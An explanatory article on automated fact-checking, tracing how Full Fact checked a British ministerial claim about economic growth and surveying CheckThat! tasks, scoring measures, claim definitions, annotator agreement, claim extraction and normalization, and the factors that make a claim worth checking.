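# Automated fact-checking and the detection of claims worth checking

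## What fact-checkers do and where software comes in

Fact-checking means comparing a public statement with the evidence and publishing the result. Newspapers, broadcasters, charities and small independent websites all do it, mostly on politicians' statements and posts that spread through social media. Automated fact-checking uses software to do parts of this work. Programs look for factual claims (statements that evidence could in principle show to be true or false) in speech, news and posts, select those worth checking, link them to earlier checks, gather evidence and propose a verdict. Much of the software only gives journalists a shorter list of claims to work from.

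Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of those who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it is false or misleading, so whether a sentence counts as disinformation depends on what the speaker knows. A fact-checker can show that a sentence is wrong by comparing it with official statistics, but showing that the speaker knew it was wrong takes other evidence, which fact-checkers seldom have.

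### One claim, from a television studio to the parliamentary record

On the morning of 19 February 2025, Dame Diana Johnson, Britain's policing minister, told Sky News that two international bodies, the IMF (International Monetary Fund) and the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), expected the UK to have "the fastest growing economy in Europe".

Full Fact, a British charity that has worked on fact-checking since 2010, noticed the claim. According to Full Fact (2025), on a normal morning one member of the team follows senior politicians' studio interviews while colleagues on a rota go through newspapers, websites and social media, with software to help them spot claims they have checked before. They see more wrong claims than they can write about, so they have to choose. Full Fact's *How we fact check* gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's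 lives, and treats wide sharing, prominent coverage and repetition as signs of that potential. The growth claim fits that description fairly well because a minister had made it on national television and several of her colleagues had said much the same in the preceding weeks.

The charity's researchers first try to establish what the speaker meant. They normally ask the claimant for a source, then collect evidence from several places, and consult outside experts when the subject is beyond them. In this case the evidence was easy to find. Full Fact's *Policing minister wrong to claim* (2025) cites the IMF's January 2025 projections, which had the UK growing by 1.6% in 2025 and 1.5% in 2026, against 2.3% and 1.8% for Spain and 3.5% and 3.3% for Poland. The OECD's December 2024 figures also put Spain, Denmark and Poland ahead of the UK in both years. The researchers also considered a more charitable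 interpretation. Both bodies expected the UK to outgrow France, Germany and Italy, the other European members of the G7 group of large economies, and a health minister who had made a similar claim in January told the charity that she had misspoken and meant "major" European economies.

Full Fact gives its verdict in a sentence, without a rating. It found that the latest figures from the two organisations do not show what the minister said they show. A second researcher reviews every article before it is published, and this one was published on the day of the interview. Full Fact then requested a correction, but Dame Diana did not respond. According to Full Fact's *After we fact check*, the charity requests corrections so that the wrong version of a claim is no longer accessible and the people who heard it learn of the error.

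Five days after her interview, the industry minister, Sarah Jones, told the House of Commons that the IMF and the OECD predicted the UK would be Europe's fastest-growing economy. Full Fact's software detected the repetition, and her office agreed to correct it (Full Fact, *Sarah Jones the latest minister to repeat inaccurate claim*, 2025). Hansard, the official record of Parliament, now reads "Europe's fastest-growing major G7 economy", which matches the projections. She was the first minister of that government to correct Hansard after hearing from the charity (Full Fact, 2025).

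The claim still came back on 28 April, when the care minister, Stephen Kinnock, said on Times Radio that the two bodies were predicting the UK would be "the highest growing economy" over the next twelve months. He had left out the reference to Europe, and both bodies had published new forecasts since February, so the researchers could not simply reuse the old article. They checked the new forecasts and found the United States, Spain and Brazil among the countries ahead of the UK, as Full Fact's *Government minister Stephen Kinnock wrong to claim* (2025) records. Kinnock did not correct his claim. By 21 May the charity had announced, in *Corrections secured, but more needed* (2025), that it would start correcting the record itself in such cases, for instance by attaching its checks to the original claims on social media or alerting broadcasters.

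### The scale of the work

The charity Full Fact published about 643 fact checks in 2025, fewer than two a day, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. Politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified 74 claims that year.

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism centre at Duke University in the United States, has tracked the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. That is more than double the total of about 180 at the end of 2016, but down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. Meta, the owner of Facebook, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States at the start of that year. The lab revises its old totals as it discovers projects it had missed. In June 2025 Ryan put the total for the end of 2024 at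 451, thirteen below the lab's current figure. Later revisions could therefore erase the fall from 441 at the end of 2025 to 437 five months later, but probably not the net loss of 23 projects in 2025.

Output has also fallen slightly. Many fact-checkers mark their articles with ClaimReview, a tag that lets search engines recognise fact checks. Ryan's 2025 census found about 38,000 tagged articles from January to May 2025, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024. The 2025 figure is roughly 250 articles a day worldwide, excluding organisations that do not use the tag.

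Fact-checkers face dozens of political interviews a day in Britain alone, along with hours of footage from Parliament, thousands of news articles and millions of posts. Full Fact's software, which some forty organisations use, takes in about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. These volumes overstate the shortage of checking capacity, since most sentences are greetings, opinions or trivia not worth checking, and one article can answer a claim that fifty people have repeated. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support an argument for automating the early steps of the work. Fact-checkers can correct only a small part of what is false in public speech, so which falsehoods get corrected depends on which claims they find and choose to check. Software that finds and ranks factual claims well should therefore help to control misinformation.

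### The same work as a chain of software tasks

Researchers have divided the fact-checker's job into tasks small enough to test one at a time. CheckThat!, a yearly competition at the European evaluation conference CLEF, uses such a division. The organisers publish examples with the correct answers, research teams build systems, and the organisers score every system on the same new examples. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the current steps: deciding whether a claim deserves human effort, searching for earlier checks of the same claim, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict and writing the article. The table lists claim detection separately, although the competition includes it in the first step, and shows what the growth claim would look like at each stage.

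| Stage | Input | Output | The growth claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | A stream of text, speech or images | The passages that contain a factual claim | The sentence about the IMF and OECD, out of a whole interview |
| Check-worthiness ranking | Sentences or posts | The same items in order of priority, or a yes or no for each | That sentence near the top of the morning's list |
| Claim matching | One claim and a collection of published fact checks | The earlier checks most useful for the new claim | Jones's words in the Commons, linked to the check of 19 February |
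| Evidence retrieval | One claim and a set of documents, or the web | The documents and passages that bear on it | The two sets of projections |
| Claim verification | A claim and the evidence | A verdict, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence | Refuted |
| Article writing | A claim, its verdict and the evidence | An article with citations | The published check |

The stages are less distinct in practice than in the table. CheckThat! has no separate contest in claim detection because its annotators decide whether a text contains a factual claim as part of judging whether it is worth checking. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021), people labelling tweets first answered questions such as whether the text contained a verifiable factual claim, whether it was harmful and whether it was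 of general interest, and then gave it a final label. Some systems also need a step called claim normalization, which rewrites a messy post as one short, self-contained claim that later stages can search for. Matching a claim to an earlier check does not always settle whether the claim is true. A program could reasonably have linked Kinnock's sentence to the February check, but somebody would still have had to look up the new forecasts.

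The automated chain leaves out two things that Full Fact did. It has no stage for contacting the claimant, which is how the charity learned that one minister had meant "major" economies, and none for requesting a correction. The process ends once the article is written. This is a considerable omission in an argument about what finally gets corrected, because the ministers' replies, or their silence, decided whether the record changed.

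### From ranked debates to whole articles, 2018 to 2026

In the first CheckThat! competition, in 2018, teams worked on what were then seen as the first and last steps of fact-checking. They ranked sentences from American political debates and speeches by how urgently they needed checking, and judged whether given claims were true, half-true or false. Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification*, took their labels from FactCheck.org, an American fact-checking organisation, and counted a sentence as check-worthy if its journalists had challenged it. Some of the material was also translated into Arabic. The 2019 edition added a search through web pages for useful evidence.

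In 2020 the organisers turned to Twitter because nobody vets a post before it spreads. The tasks ran from ranking claims to reaching a verdict, and included finding earlier fact-checks. The 2021 edition included tweet ranking in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Spanish and Turkish, and added a task on judging whole news articles. Later editions covered more subjects. Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab*, list tasks on political bias, subjective language, persuasion techniques and finding authorities who could confirm or deny a rumour. By 2024 there were six tasks in fifteen languages. Of the six, only check-worthiness was a core step in checking a claim, and it was the only task that every edition so far had included.

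Then it dropped out. The four tasks of 2025, which Alam, Struß and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*, summarise, were subjectivity, claim normalization, numerical claims and scientific discourse on the web. None of the three tasks of 2026 asks entrants to rank claims by check-worthiness either:

- Given a post that mentions a scientific study without linking to it, find the study.
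- Given a claim with numbers or dates in it, some evidence and twenty lines of reasoning that an LLM (a large language model, trained on very large amounts of text to follow written instructions) has produced about the claim, rank the lines of reasoning and derive a verdict from the best ones.
- Given a claim, its verdict and the documents that a fact-checker consulted, write the full article.

The organisers chose numerical claims because numbers can make a statement seem more credible than it is, and because such claims have proved harder for LLMs to verify than others. The article task is new to the competition. According to *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), entrants had to present the claim, discuss the evidence and write a conclusion that agrees with the verdict. Since the organisers supply the verdict, a good article does not show that the system could have reached it unaided.

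Struß and colleagues still put check-worthiness first in the chain and note that experts have repeatedly called it particularly important to them. The disappearance of ranking is therefore not a sign that researchers had finished with it.

### Measuring whether a program chose well

Suppose a program takes ten sentences from an interview with a local politician and ranks them from most to least worth checking, and a fact-checker separately marks the four that deserve a check.

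| Rank | Sentence | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violent crime in this city has doubled since 2020. | Yes |
| 2 | Our party was founded in 1921. | No |
| 3 | One child in five here waits over a year for a dentist. | Yes |
| 4 | The hospital has lost 300 nurses since March. | Yes |
| 5 | I spent forty minutes on the bus this morning. | No |
| 6 | I believe this city deserves better. | No |
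| 7 | The last mayor let everybody down. | No |
| 8 | They have stopped testing the drinking water. | Yes |
| 9 | Thank you for having me. | No |
| 10 | Shall we take the next question? | No |

Suppose the program flags only the top five items. Precision is the share of flagged items that were correct to flag, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of all such items that the program flagged, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75, because it missed the drinking water item. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

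That figure covers only the "yes" class. F1 for the "no" class, calculated the same way, is 0.73. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.70. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size and comes out almost the same here, though the two averages can differ widely when one class is rare. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless in that case. In the 2018 English data, only 282 of 8,946 sentences were check-worthy, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 97% of the time.

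Fact-checkers with an hour to spare care about the top of the list, and two further measures reflect this. Precision at k is the precision of the first k items: 2 out of 3 at k = 3, and 3 out of 5 at k = 5. Average precision takes in the whole order. At each rank where a check-worthy sentence stands, one computes the precision down to that point, then adds up the results and divides by the number of check-worthy sentences:

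(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/8) ÷ 4 = 0.73

If the program moved the party's founding date from second place to fifth, it would still flag the same five sentences, so its precision, recall and F1 would not change. Its average precision would rise to 0.88, because the three good sentences would now come first.

The early CheckThat! editions officially ranked entries by MAP, the mean of average precision over several debates. By 2024 the organisers had recast check-worthiness as a yes-or-no decision and scored it by F1 on the "yes" class. Scores in 2018 were low, with the best official entry in English reaching a MAP of 0.133 and an unofficial extra run by a Copenhagen team reaching 0.181, compared with 0.049 for a random order. Both the programs and the labels contributed to the low scores. If a program ranked highly a sentence that the journalists at FactCheck.org could well have checked but did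 not, the scoring counted it as a mistake. Nakov and colleagues had the same problem in 2021 with labels from PolitiFact, another American fact-checking outlet, whose journalists check only a few claims from each debate, so they searched the test debates by hand for sentences the labels had missed.

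## What counts as a checkable factual claim

A statement is a checkable factual claim if evidence could in principle show it to be true or false. Programs that detect such claims are scored against sentences labelled by people, who often disagree about which ones qualify. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024) note in their survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* that claim detection tends to ignore whether the evidence exists, because the search for evidence comes later. A sentence can therefore be a factual claim and still receive the verdict "not enough evidence".

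Much of an interview consists of other kinds of speech. The table puts one subject, children's dental care, into eight forms.

| Kind of speech | Example | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | One child in five here waits over a year for a dentist. | Health service records can show it true or false. |
| Opinion | The council has handled dentistry badly. | Evidence bears on it, but people who accept the same facts can still differ. |
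| Value judgement | No child should have to wait for a dentist. | Nothing directly. It says how things ought to be. |
| Prediction | By 2030 the wait will be two years. | Nothing settles it yet, though its assumptions may be open to checking. |
| Promise | We will open three new clinics. | Later events will show whether the speaker kept it. |
| Question | Where have all the dentists gone? | It asserts nothing, but it assumes that dentists have left. |
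| Slogan | Healthy teeth for every child! | It is too thin to test. |
| Personal experience | I waited two hours with my daughter on Tuesday. | It is true or false, but outsiders can seldom find out which. |

A sentence can mix opinion, personal experience and factual claims. "I believe the waiting list has doubled" is phrased as an opinion but makes a factual claim. A parent's account of her own two-hour wait becomes checkable when she says that all parents in the town wait that long. Annotators need rules for labeling such sentences.

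### Three working definitions

ClaimBuster, a claim-finding system from the University of Texas at Arlington, was trained on sentences that candidates spoke in American presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* how coders sorted 23,533 of these sentences into three classes. A non-factual sentence contains no factual claim, for example "I think the Head Start program is a great program", which refers to a federal preschool scheme. An unimportant factual sentence contains a claim whose truth would not interest the general public, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years". A check-worthy factual sentence contains a claim whose truth would interest the public, such as "we've had a net loss of one hundred and sixty-three thousand jobs". About 66% of the sentences were non-factual, 10%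 unimportant and 24% check-worthy.

The three labels answer two questions at once, whether a sentence is factual and whether anybody would care. Full Fact wanted to keep these apart because it regarded importance as an editorial judgement that changes with the news. During the 2015 general election its volunteers had worked with a one-line definition, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", which left too many cases open. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, replaced it with seven categories, on the theory that choosing a category makes people think harder than answering yes or no:

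- personal experience ("I can't save for a deposit")
- a quantity in the past or present
- a correlation or cause
- a current law or rule of operation
- a prediction
- any other type of claim, including voting records, quotations and definitions
- not a claim

To train software, the researchers then merged these categories into two classes. Quantities, causes, laws and predictions became claims, and the other three categories, including "other type of claim", became non-claims. The researchers counted "other type of claim" as a non-claim because volunteers kept confusing it with "not a claim" and because Full Fact seldom wrote about such claims. As a result, "She just lost a parliamentary vote" counts as a non-claim, though it is easy to check. The final scheme covers the claims that the charity wanted its software to find, which are only some of the claims that can be checked.

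Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) stay closer to the question of whether evidence could settle a statement. In *AFaCTA*, a method for labelling claims with the help of an LLM, they count a statement as verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough detail to know what to look up. "Birmingham is small" is too vague. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, but it leaves open whether to compare area or population. Specifying population would make it verifiable. An opinion also counts if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact. The researchers object to schemes that exclude every opinion, since a false claim that a malaria drug cures Covid can do as much harm with "I believe" in front of it.

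In the 2021 CheckThat! data, the check-worthy label does not always match whether a claim can be verified. A tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people is labeled check-worthy, although no evidence could establish their motives. A tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown is labeled not check-worthy, although it is easy to verify.

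### How far annotators agreed

Raw agreement can mislead because two people who label at random will often agree. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa (for two people) or Krippendorff's alpha (for any number), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In the main AFaCTA test, 64% of sentences were labeled factual claims. Two people who each marked 64% of sentences as factual claims at random would agree on about 54% of all sentences. The two experts' kappa of 0.69 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 86% of sentences, since (0.857 − 0.538) ÷ (1 − 0.538) = 0.69.

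| Scheme | Text | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Presidential debates | Three | No coefficient; selected coders made 5% errors on test sentences |
| Full Fact | Subtitles of political TV shows | Seven | Alpha 0.46 |
| Full Fact | The same | Two, with quantities, causes, laws and predictions as claims | Alpha 0.53 |
| Full Fact | The same | Two, with only quantities as claims and two categories left out | Alpha 0.70 |
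| AFaCTA | Governors' speeches | Two | Kappa 0.69 |
| AFaCTA | Tweets about Covid | Two | Kappa 0.58 |

The ClaimBuster figure is the hardest to interpret. The researchers mixed sentences with known answers into everyone's work, scored the 405 participants on them, and kept the 101 who scored well enough. They excluded anyone who confused non-factual with check-worthy sentences more than about 7% of the time, so the low error rate partly reflects the selection. The number of labels each sentence needed is a better sign of difficulty. Labelling stopped once at least two of the selected participants had chosen the same label and they formed a majority. Two labels were enough for 58% of sentences, but for only 35% of those that ended up as unimportant factual sentences, so this middle class was the hardest to label.

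Full Fact used 80 volunteers and AFaCTA used two doctoral students who knew the research literature, so the table cannot show which definition is clearer. Comparisons within one scheme are safer. Regrouping the same Full Fact annotations raised alpha from 0.46 to 0.70, mainly because annotators disagreed most about whether a sentence was an "other type of claim" or "not a claim". People recognise numbers more reliably than claims in general. The researchers nevertheless chose a grouping with lower agreement, 0.53, because fact-checkers did not want to miss other types of claim. They then kept only sentences with a clear majority, which removed about a quarter of the 6,304, presumably including many of the difficult ones. A program's score on the remaining sentences therefore probably overstates its performance.

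Ni and colleagues found a hint that disagreement over what counts as a factual claim comes partly from the sentences themselves. They had GPT-4 judge each sentence in three ways: by answering directly, by extracting the factual part step by step, and by debating arguments for and against. The two human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.74 on the sentences where all three methods gave the same answer, about half of the total, and 0.63 on the rest.

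### Sentences that strain the definitions

"Crime is out of control" fails AFaCTA's test for a factual claim because it names no offence, place, period or measure, though a listener may well take it for one. ClaimBuster's training examples include "Government spending has gone completely out of control" as a check-worthy sentence, but only because the speaker goes on to mention a ten-trillion-dollar debt. A fact-checker who answers the crime remark with figures for recorded burglaries has chosen a specific claim for the speaker, who can reply that he meant something else.

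A claim can give an exact number and still leave out the context needed to interpret it. One candidate told a debate audience that when others tried to reduce taxes, his opponent "voted against that 127 times". This would count as factual under all the definitions, since it gives a quantity that can be checked against a voting record. But it doesn't say how many votes there were in total, or how many of the 127 were repeat votes on one bill. Someone who counts 127 votes will confirm the claim without changing the impression it gave listeners, so a sentence can mislead even when its only claim is true.

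A reported statement contains two claims, that someone said something and that what they said is true. AFaCTA's instructions tell the model to treat citing another person's words as a verifiable act. Full Fact's volunteers had to label quotations "other", a category that was discarded when the classes were merged. ClaimBuster's coders needed fourteen labels to decide that a sentence was check-worthy when a candidate recounted what Senator Kennedy had said about "trigger-happy Republicans", and six people skipped it. Which claim matters depends on what the audience takes away. When the policing minister cited the IMF and the OECD on British growth, Full Fact checked what the two organisations had forecast, because their authority made the remark persuasive. If a minister quotes a rumour to deny it, checking the quotation would be beside the point.

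A question can contain a claim without asserting it. One of Full Fact's volunteers asked how to label a question about why "unelected officials in Brussels" should make rules against selling bananas in large bunches. The charity decided that a question counts as whatever claims it implicitly contains. ClaimBuster's guidelines put many questions among the non-factual sentences, so a coder following them might not label this one as a claim. The question presupposes that the rules exist, because it would not make sense otherwise. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it is still assumed when the sentence is negated. "Officials should not make these banana rules" still assumes that the rules exist. Under AFaCTA, some presuppositions count as claims, depending on whether the sentence explicitly presents the fact. A governor who thanks "my wife of 34 years" has presented the length of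 his marriage, whereas somebody who calls a pizza delicious has not presented the claim that pizza is food. This rule works for thanks and boasts, but it is less clear how it applies to the banana question, where the existence of a rule is only partly explicit.

Statements about the future divide the schemes most sharply. ClaimBuster classifies "I'm simply not going to do that" as non-factual because the speaker is making a promise or describing a plan. AFaCTA accepts "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" because one can check whether the roads improve. Full Fact has a category for predictions and gives as an example a forecast by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, that school funding would fall by 5% in real terms by 2019. That example is easier than most because, even before the fall could be checked, a fact-checker could check whether the IFS had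 forecast it and whether the speaker had the figure right. When a prediction doesn't cite an existing forecast, a fact-checker can test only its assumptions, and a failed forecast does not show that the person who made it said anything false at the time.

### Claims inside hate speech

People often combine insults with factual claims. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) studied 227 hateful and 294 non-hateful messages from a white supremacist forum. They took claims that earlier researchers and an LLM had extracted from the messages and labelled each claim separately using ClaimBuster's three categories. One check-worthy example gives the percentage of abortion clinics that are in Black communities, which could be checked against a list of addresses. Another message begins with the true statement that Africa is rich in natural resources and uses it to introduce a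 contemptuous falsehood about Africans. A program that extracted only the first statement would find a supported claim and miss the purpose of the message.

Three experts labelled all 1,615 claims. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.537 for the three labels and 0.570 for check-worthy against the rest, and all three agreed on just over half the claims. By the final human labels, 50% of the claims in hateful messages were check-worthy, compared with 33% in the others. The shares of factual claims, whether check-worthy or not, were nearly equal at 68% and 65%, but the annotators thought the public would care about a larger share of the factual claims in hateful messages.

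The researchers selected the longest argumentative messages, so these shares do not apply to hate speech in general, much of which is slurs and short abuse with nothing to check. Within their sample, hateful messages with at least one check-worthy claim scored higher for harassment on OpenAI's moderation tool (0.73 versus 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), though the effect was small.

### Taking a claim out of its setting

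A sentence judged to be factual must still be turned into a claim that can be looked up on its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft method that uses an LLM in three steps to do this for the long answers that chatbots write.

In the selection step, the model removes whatever cannot be verified. For example, it drops "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about a neutron star but keeps the spin rate of up to 600 rotations a second. In another sentence, it keeps the claim that human activity threatens some species but drops the prediction that they may not survive without conservation.

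In the disambiguation step, the model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on what the sentence means in context. If they would, the model writes the meaning out. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. One discarded example begins "According to CNN", praises solar power and adds that it could dominate the American grid in ten years. The reader cannot tell whether CNN or the writer made the second statement, or from what year to count the ten. Discarding ambiguous sentences is a sensible precaution with a chatbot's answer, but politicians are often ambiguous on purpose, and the Claimify paper includes no tests on political speech.

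In the decomposition step, the model splits the remaining text into single claims and adds missing context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a checker which words were inferred.

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly makes two claims, but one could also extract the claims that at least one state has a ban or that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson cite several studies in which finer splitting did not reliably improve fact-checking, so they leave how finely claims are split out of their measures of quality.

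Missing context can cause a fact-checking program to mark an accurate statement false. Suppose John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric cars, argues for government regulation. A program extracts "John Smith supports government regulations", finds that he opposes regulation of health care, and marks the claim false. Other gaps are harmless. For example, "the court" that halted the Florida recount can only mean the US Supreme Court. One study therefore tested whether a gap changes the result. An LLM wrote the fullest possible version of each extracted claim, a program searched the web for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and an LLM with another prompt judged whether the evidence supported each version.

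With Google as the search engine, the short and full versions of Claimify's claims received different verdicts in 11.5% of cases. In a further 7.9%, both passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" was cut from a sentence describing him as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and a search might confirm it with a page about a man who designs buildings. Claimify did slightly better than the three other extraction methods, with 80.6% acceptable results against about 78%. All four therefore lost context that mattered in roughly a fifth of their claims, even though they were working on tidy written answers.

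Claimify's larger advantage was in skipping sentences that contain no factual claim. Three annotators marked which sentences in 396 chatbot answers contained one. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.44 in a first practice round to 0.72 in the main round, after they discussed their disagreements. Claimify's F1 against those labels was 0.935. One competitor, a single prompt with no instructions for sentences without a claim, extracted claims from 97% of such sentences.

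### From a messy post to one claim

Social media posts are harder to break into claims than chatbot answers. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) introduced claim normalization, which rewrites a post as one short claim to help fact-checkers recognise the same claim in other wording. Its dataset pairs 6,388 English posts, averaging about 45 words, with claims published by fact-checking organisations, averaging about 16 words. In 2025, the CheckThat! lab ran the task in twenty languages with some 28,000 pairs (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization*).

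One English post in that collection asks readers three times whether they find something worth considering. It then lists forty years of research without an HIV vaccine, at least a hundred years without a cancer vaccine, and continuing research without a common cold vaccine, and ends by asking about a Covid vaccine in less than a year.

Cleaning removes the hashtags and the repeated question. Splitting gives four claims, one for each disease. Restoring context means adding dates, since "forty years" only makes sense for a post written around 2020, and "less than a year" needs a starting point. "No vaccine for cancer" is too broad, because vaccines against the human papillomavirus (HPV) prevent most cervical cancers. The closing question is the point of the post. It suggests that a vaccine made so quickly cannot be trusted, but the writer never states this, so anyone rewriting the post has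 to add it.

The fact-checkers' own version, which the competition treated as the correct answer, is that vaccines for HIV, colds and cancer "should deter you from getting the Covid-19 vaccine". Taken literally, it refers to vaccines that the post says do not exist, and it gives advice where a factual claim should be. Different rewrites of the same post send a fact-checker to different evidence:

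| Rewrite | What a fact-checker would look up | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In 2020 there was no vaccine against HIV. | Lists of licensed vaccines | Supported |
| No vaccine prevents any cancer. | Studies of the HPV vaccine | Refuted |
| Covid-19 vaccines are unsafe because developers made them in under a year. | Trial results and safety monitoring | Refuted |
| Other missing vaccines should deter you from having this one. | Nothing, since it is advice | None |

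The third rewrite is probably the most useful, but it strays furthest from the writer's words, and he could fairly answer that he only asked a question.

Other reference claims alter the meaning less, but still change what has to be checked. A post on cooking with aluminium foil states that raised aluminium levels "have been linked to" Alzheimer's disease, but the reference claim is that such cooking causes it. A post advising parents to add a six-year-old to "one of ur credit cards" became a claim about all credit cards, which a single bank's refusal would refute. One writer attacked an organisation called Hope4Cancer for linking root canal treatment to cancer, but the reference claims keep only the allegation she was attacking. In a French example from 2025, a post about a baby born in a landslide in Bafoussam, Cameroon, became "Born during the landslide in Bafoussam", which omits who was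 born.

Sundriyal and colleagues think that having fact-checkers write the claims protects quality, since no outside annotator could introduce bias. But fact-checkers write a claim for the article they are publishing, and that article may address a more popular version of the rumour than the post in the data does. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), by one of the competing teams, also reports pairs in which the text gives too little context to derive the rewritten claim.

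The scoring does not catch these shifts in meaning. Entrants received a METEOR score, which, as *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) explains, matches a system's output to the fact-checkers' wording by exact words, word stems and synonyms. If the fact-checkers wrote "causes", a program that faithfully kept "linked to" would score lower than one that wrote "causes". In the seven languages for which entrants had no training examples, the best scores ranged from 0.13 for Korean to 0.53 for Telugu, but these scores do not show how often a rewrite changed the claim.

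The DS@GT team noticed that many test posts closely resembled posts in the training data, which may partly explain the success in the other thirteen languages. For each test post, the team found the most similar training post and combined the claim already written for that training post with a rewrite by an LLM. The team came first in seven of the thirteen languages with training examples and in none of the seven without.

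## What makes a claim worth checking

Check-worthiness is how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's limited time, given its importance, its reach and the harm it could do. This judgement depends on what else needs checking at the time, so it can change even if the claim stays the same. A fact-checker may check a remark on a quiet Sunday that she would ignore on the day of a national budget.

Five other properties often go together with check-worthiness. The table uses invented examples to separate each of them from it.

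| Property | Meaning | Has the property, hardly worth checking | Lacks the property, worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Evidence could in principle settle the claim. | "Our party was founded in 1921." | None |
| Falsity | The claim is wrong. | The same sentence, when the right year is 1922. | "The school roof contains asbestos", which is true, though many parents think it a smear. |
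| Virality | The claim spreads fast and far. | A video of a dog driving a bus, which viewers share as a joke. | A wrong figure for a drug's side effects in a briefing that only the health minister reads. |
| Newsworthiness | Editors would want to report it. | "I am resigning tonight", from a prime minister on live television. | A mistake about hospital statistics that ministers have repeated for ten years. |
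| Harm | Somebody suffers if others act on it. | A teacher's home address, posted correctly for people who are angry with her. | A harmless fake photograph that half the country believes and that can teach readers to spot the next one. |

Checkability is the only one of the five that a claim must have, because a fact-checker can do nothing with a claim that no evidence could settle. For *Misinformation as a Harm*, Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries, who said they leave aside opinions, predictions, vague statements and the wilder conspiracy theories. They also put off claims that would take too long to check. One Ukrainian fact-checker described writing to the press office of a large international company and getting no answer. Sehat and her co-authors concede that many potentially harmful conspiracy theories cannot be verified or refuted.

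Fact-checkers cannot select claims for being false, because they have not checked them yet. They can only suspect that a claim is false, and some also publish many checks of claims that turn out to be right. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found that 28.65% of the articles at Snopes, an American site known for checking rumours, rated the claim true or mostly true, compared with 10.95% at PolitiFact.

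### The same sentence in another setting

If a councillor on local radio and a prime minister on national radio make the same mistake in the same words, Full Fact is more likely to write about the prime minister's version, although its staff would like to cover both.

The harm a false claim can do depends as much on where it spreads as on who makes it. In 2026 false claims about the health benefits of unpasteurised milk spread widely in Hong Kong, and many people believed them. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, judge that the claims could do little harm there because unpasteurised milk is not available in the city. The same claims would deserve a quick response in a farming district where people can buy raw milk at the farm gate. An Indian fact-checker told Sehat and colleagues that a simple rumour about child kidnapping had caused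 several deaths in his country, where religious riots had left tensions that such a rumour could inflame.

Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on timing. In March 2026, fake pictures circulated of Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, in a hospital bed. A false story about a candidate's health can move votes during a campaign, but Sunak had left office and no election was due, so Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues could think of nothing harmful that believers might do. Fact-checks also need to be timely. A South African fact-checker described having to publish quickly during a week of fast-moving protests because a check published a week later would have come too late.

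A claim's importance also depends on the other claims in circulation. One of the Ukrainian interviewees mentioned a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem. The picture is a joke on its own, but among hundreds of posts against vaccines it makes Tyson look like one more celebrity who opposes them.

Someone who reads only a transcript can judge whether a sentence makes a factual claim much better than whether it is worth checking. For example, the coders who labelled sentences for the ClaimBuster system had to decide whether the public would care about remarks that presidential candidates made as long ago as 1960.

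### What fact-checkers say they look for

Full Fact's staff say choosing claims to check is "not an exact science". They consider a claim's prominence, repetition and potential harm to people, institutions and the democratic process. They also consider how wrong it is, whether they can get it corrected, whether it is new, whether readers have asked about it or would want to read about it, and whether they can attach the finished check to posts on Meta's platforms. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues add a claim's value for teaching, as an example of how a type of deception works.

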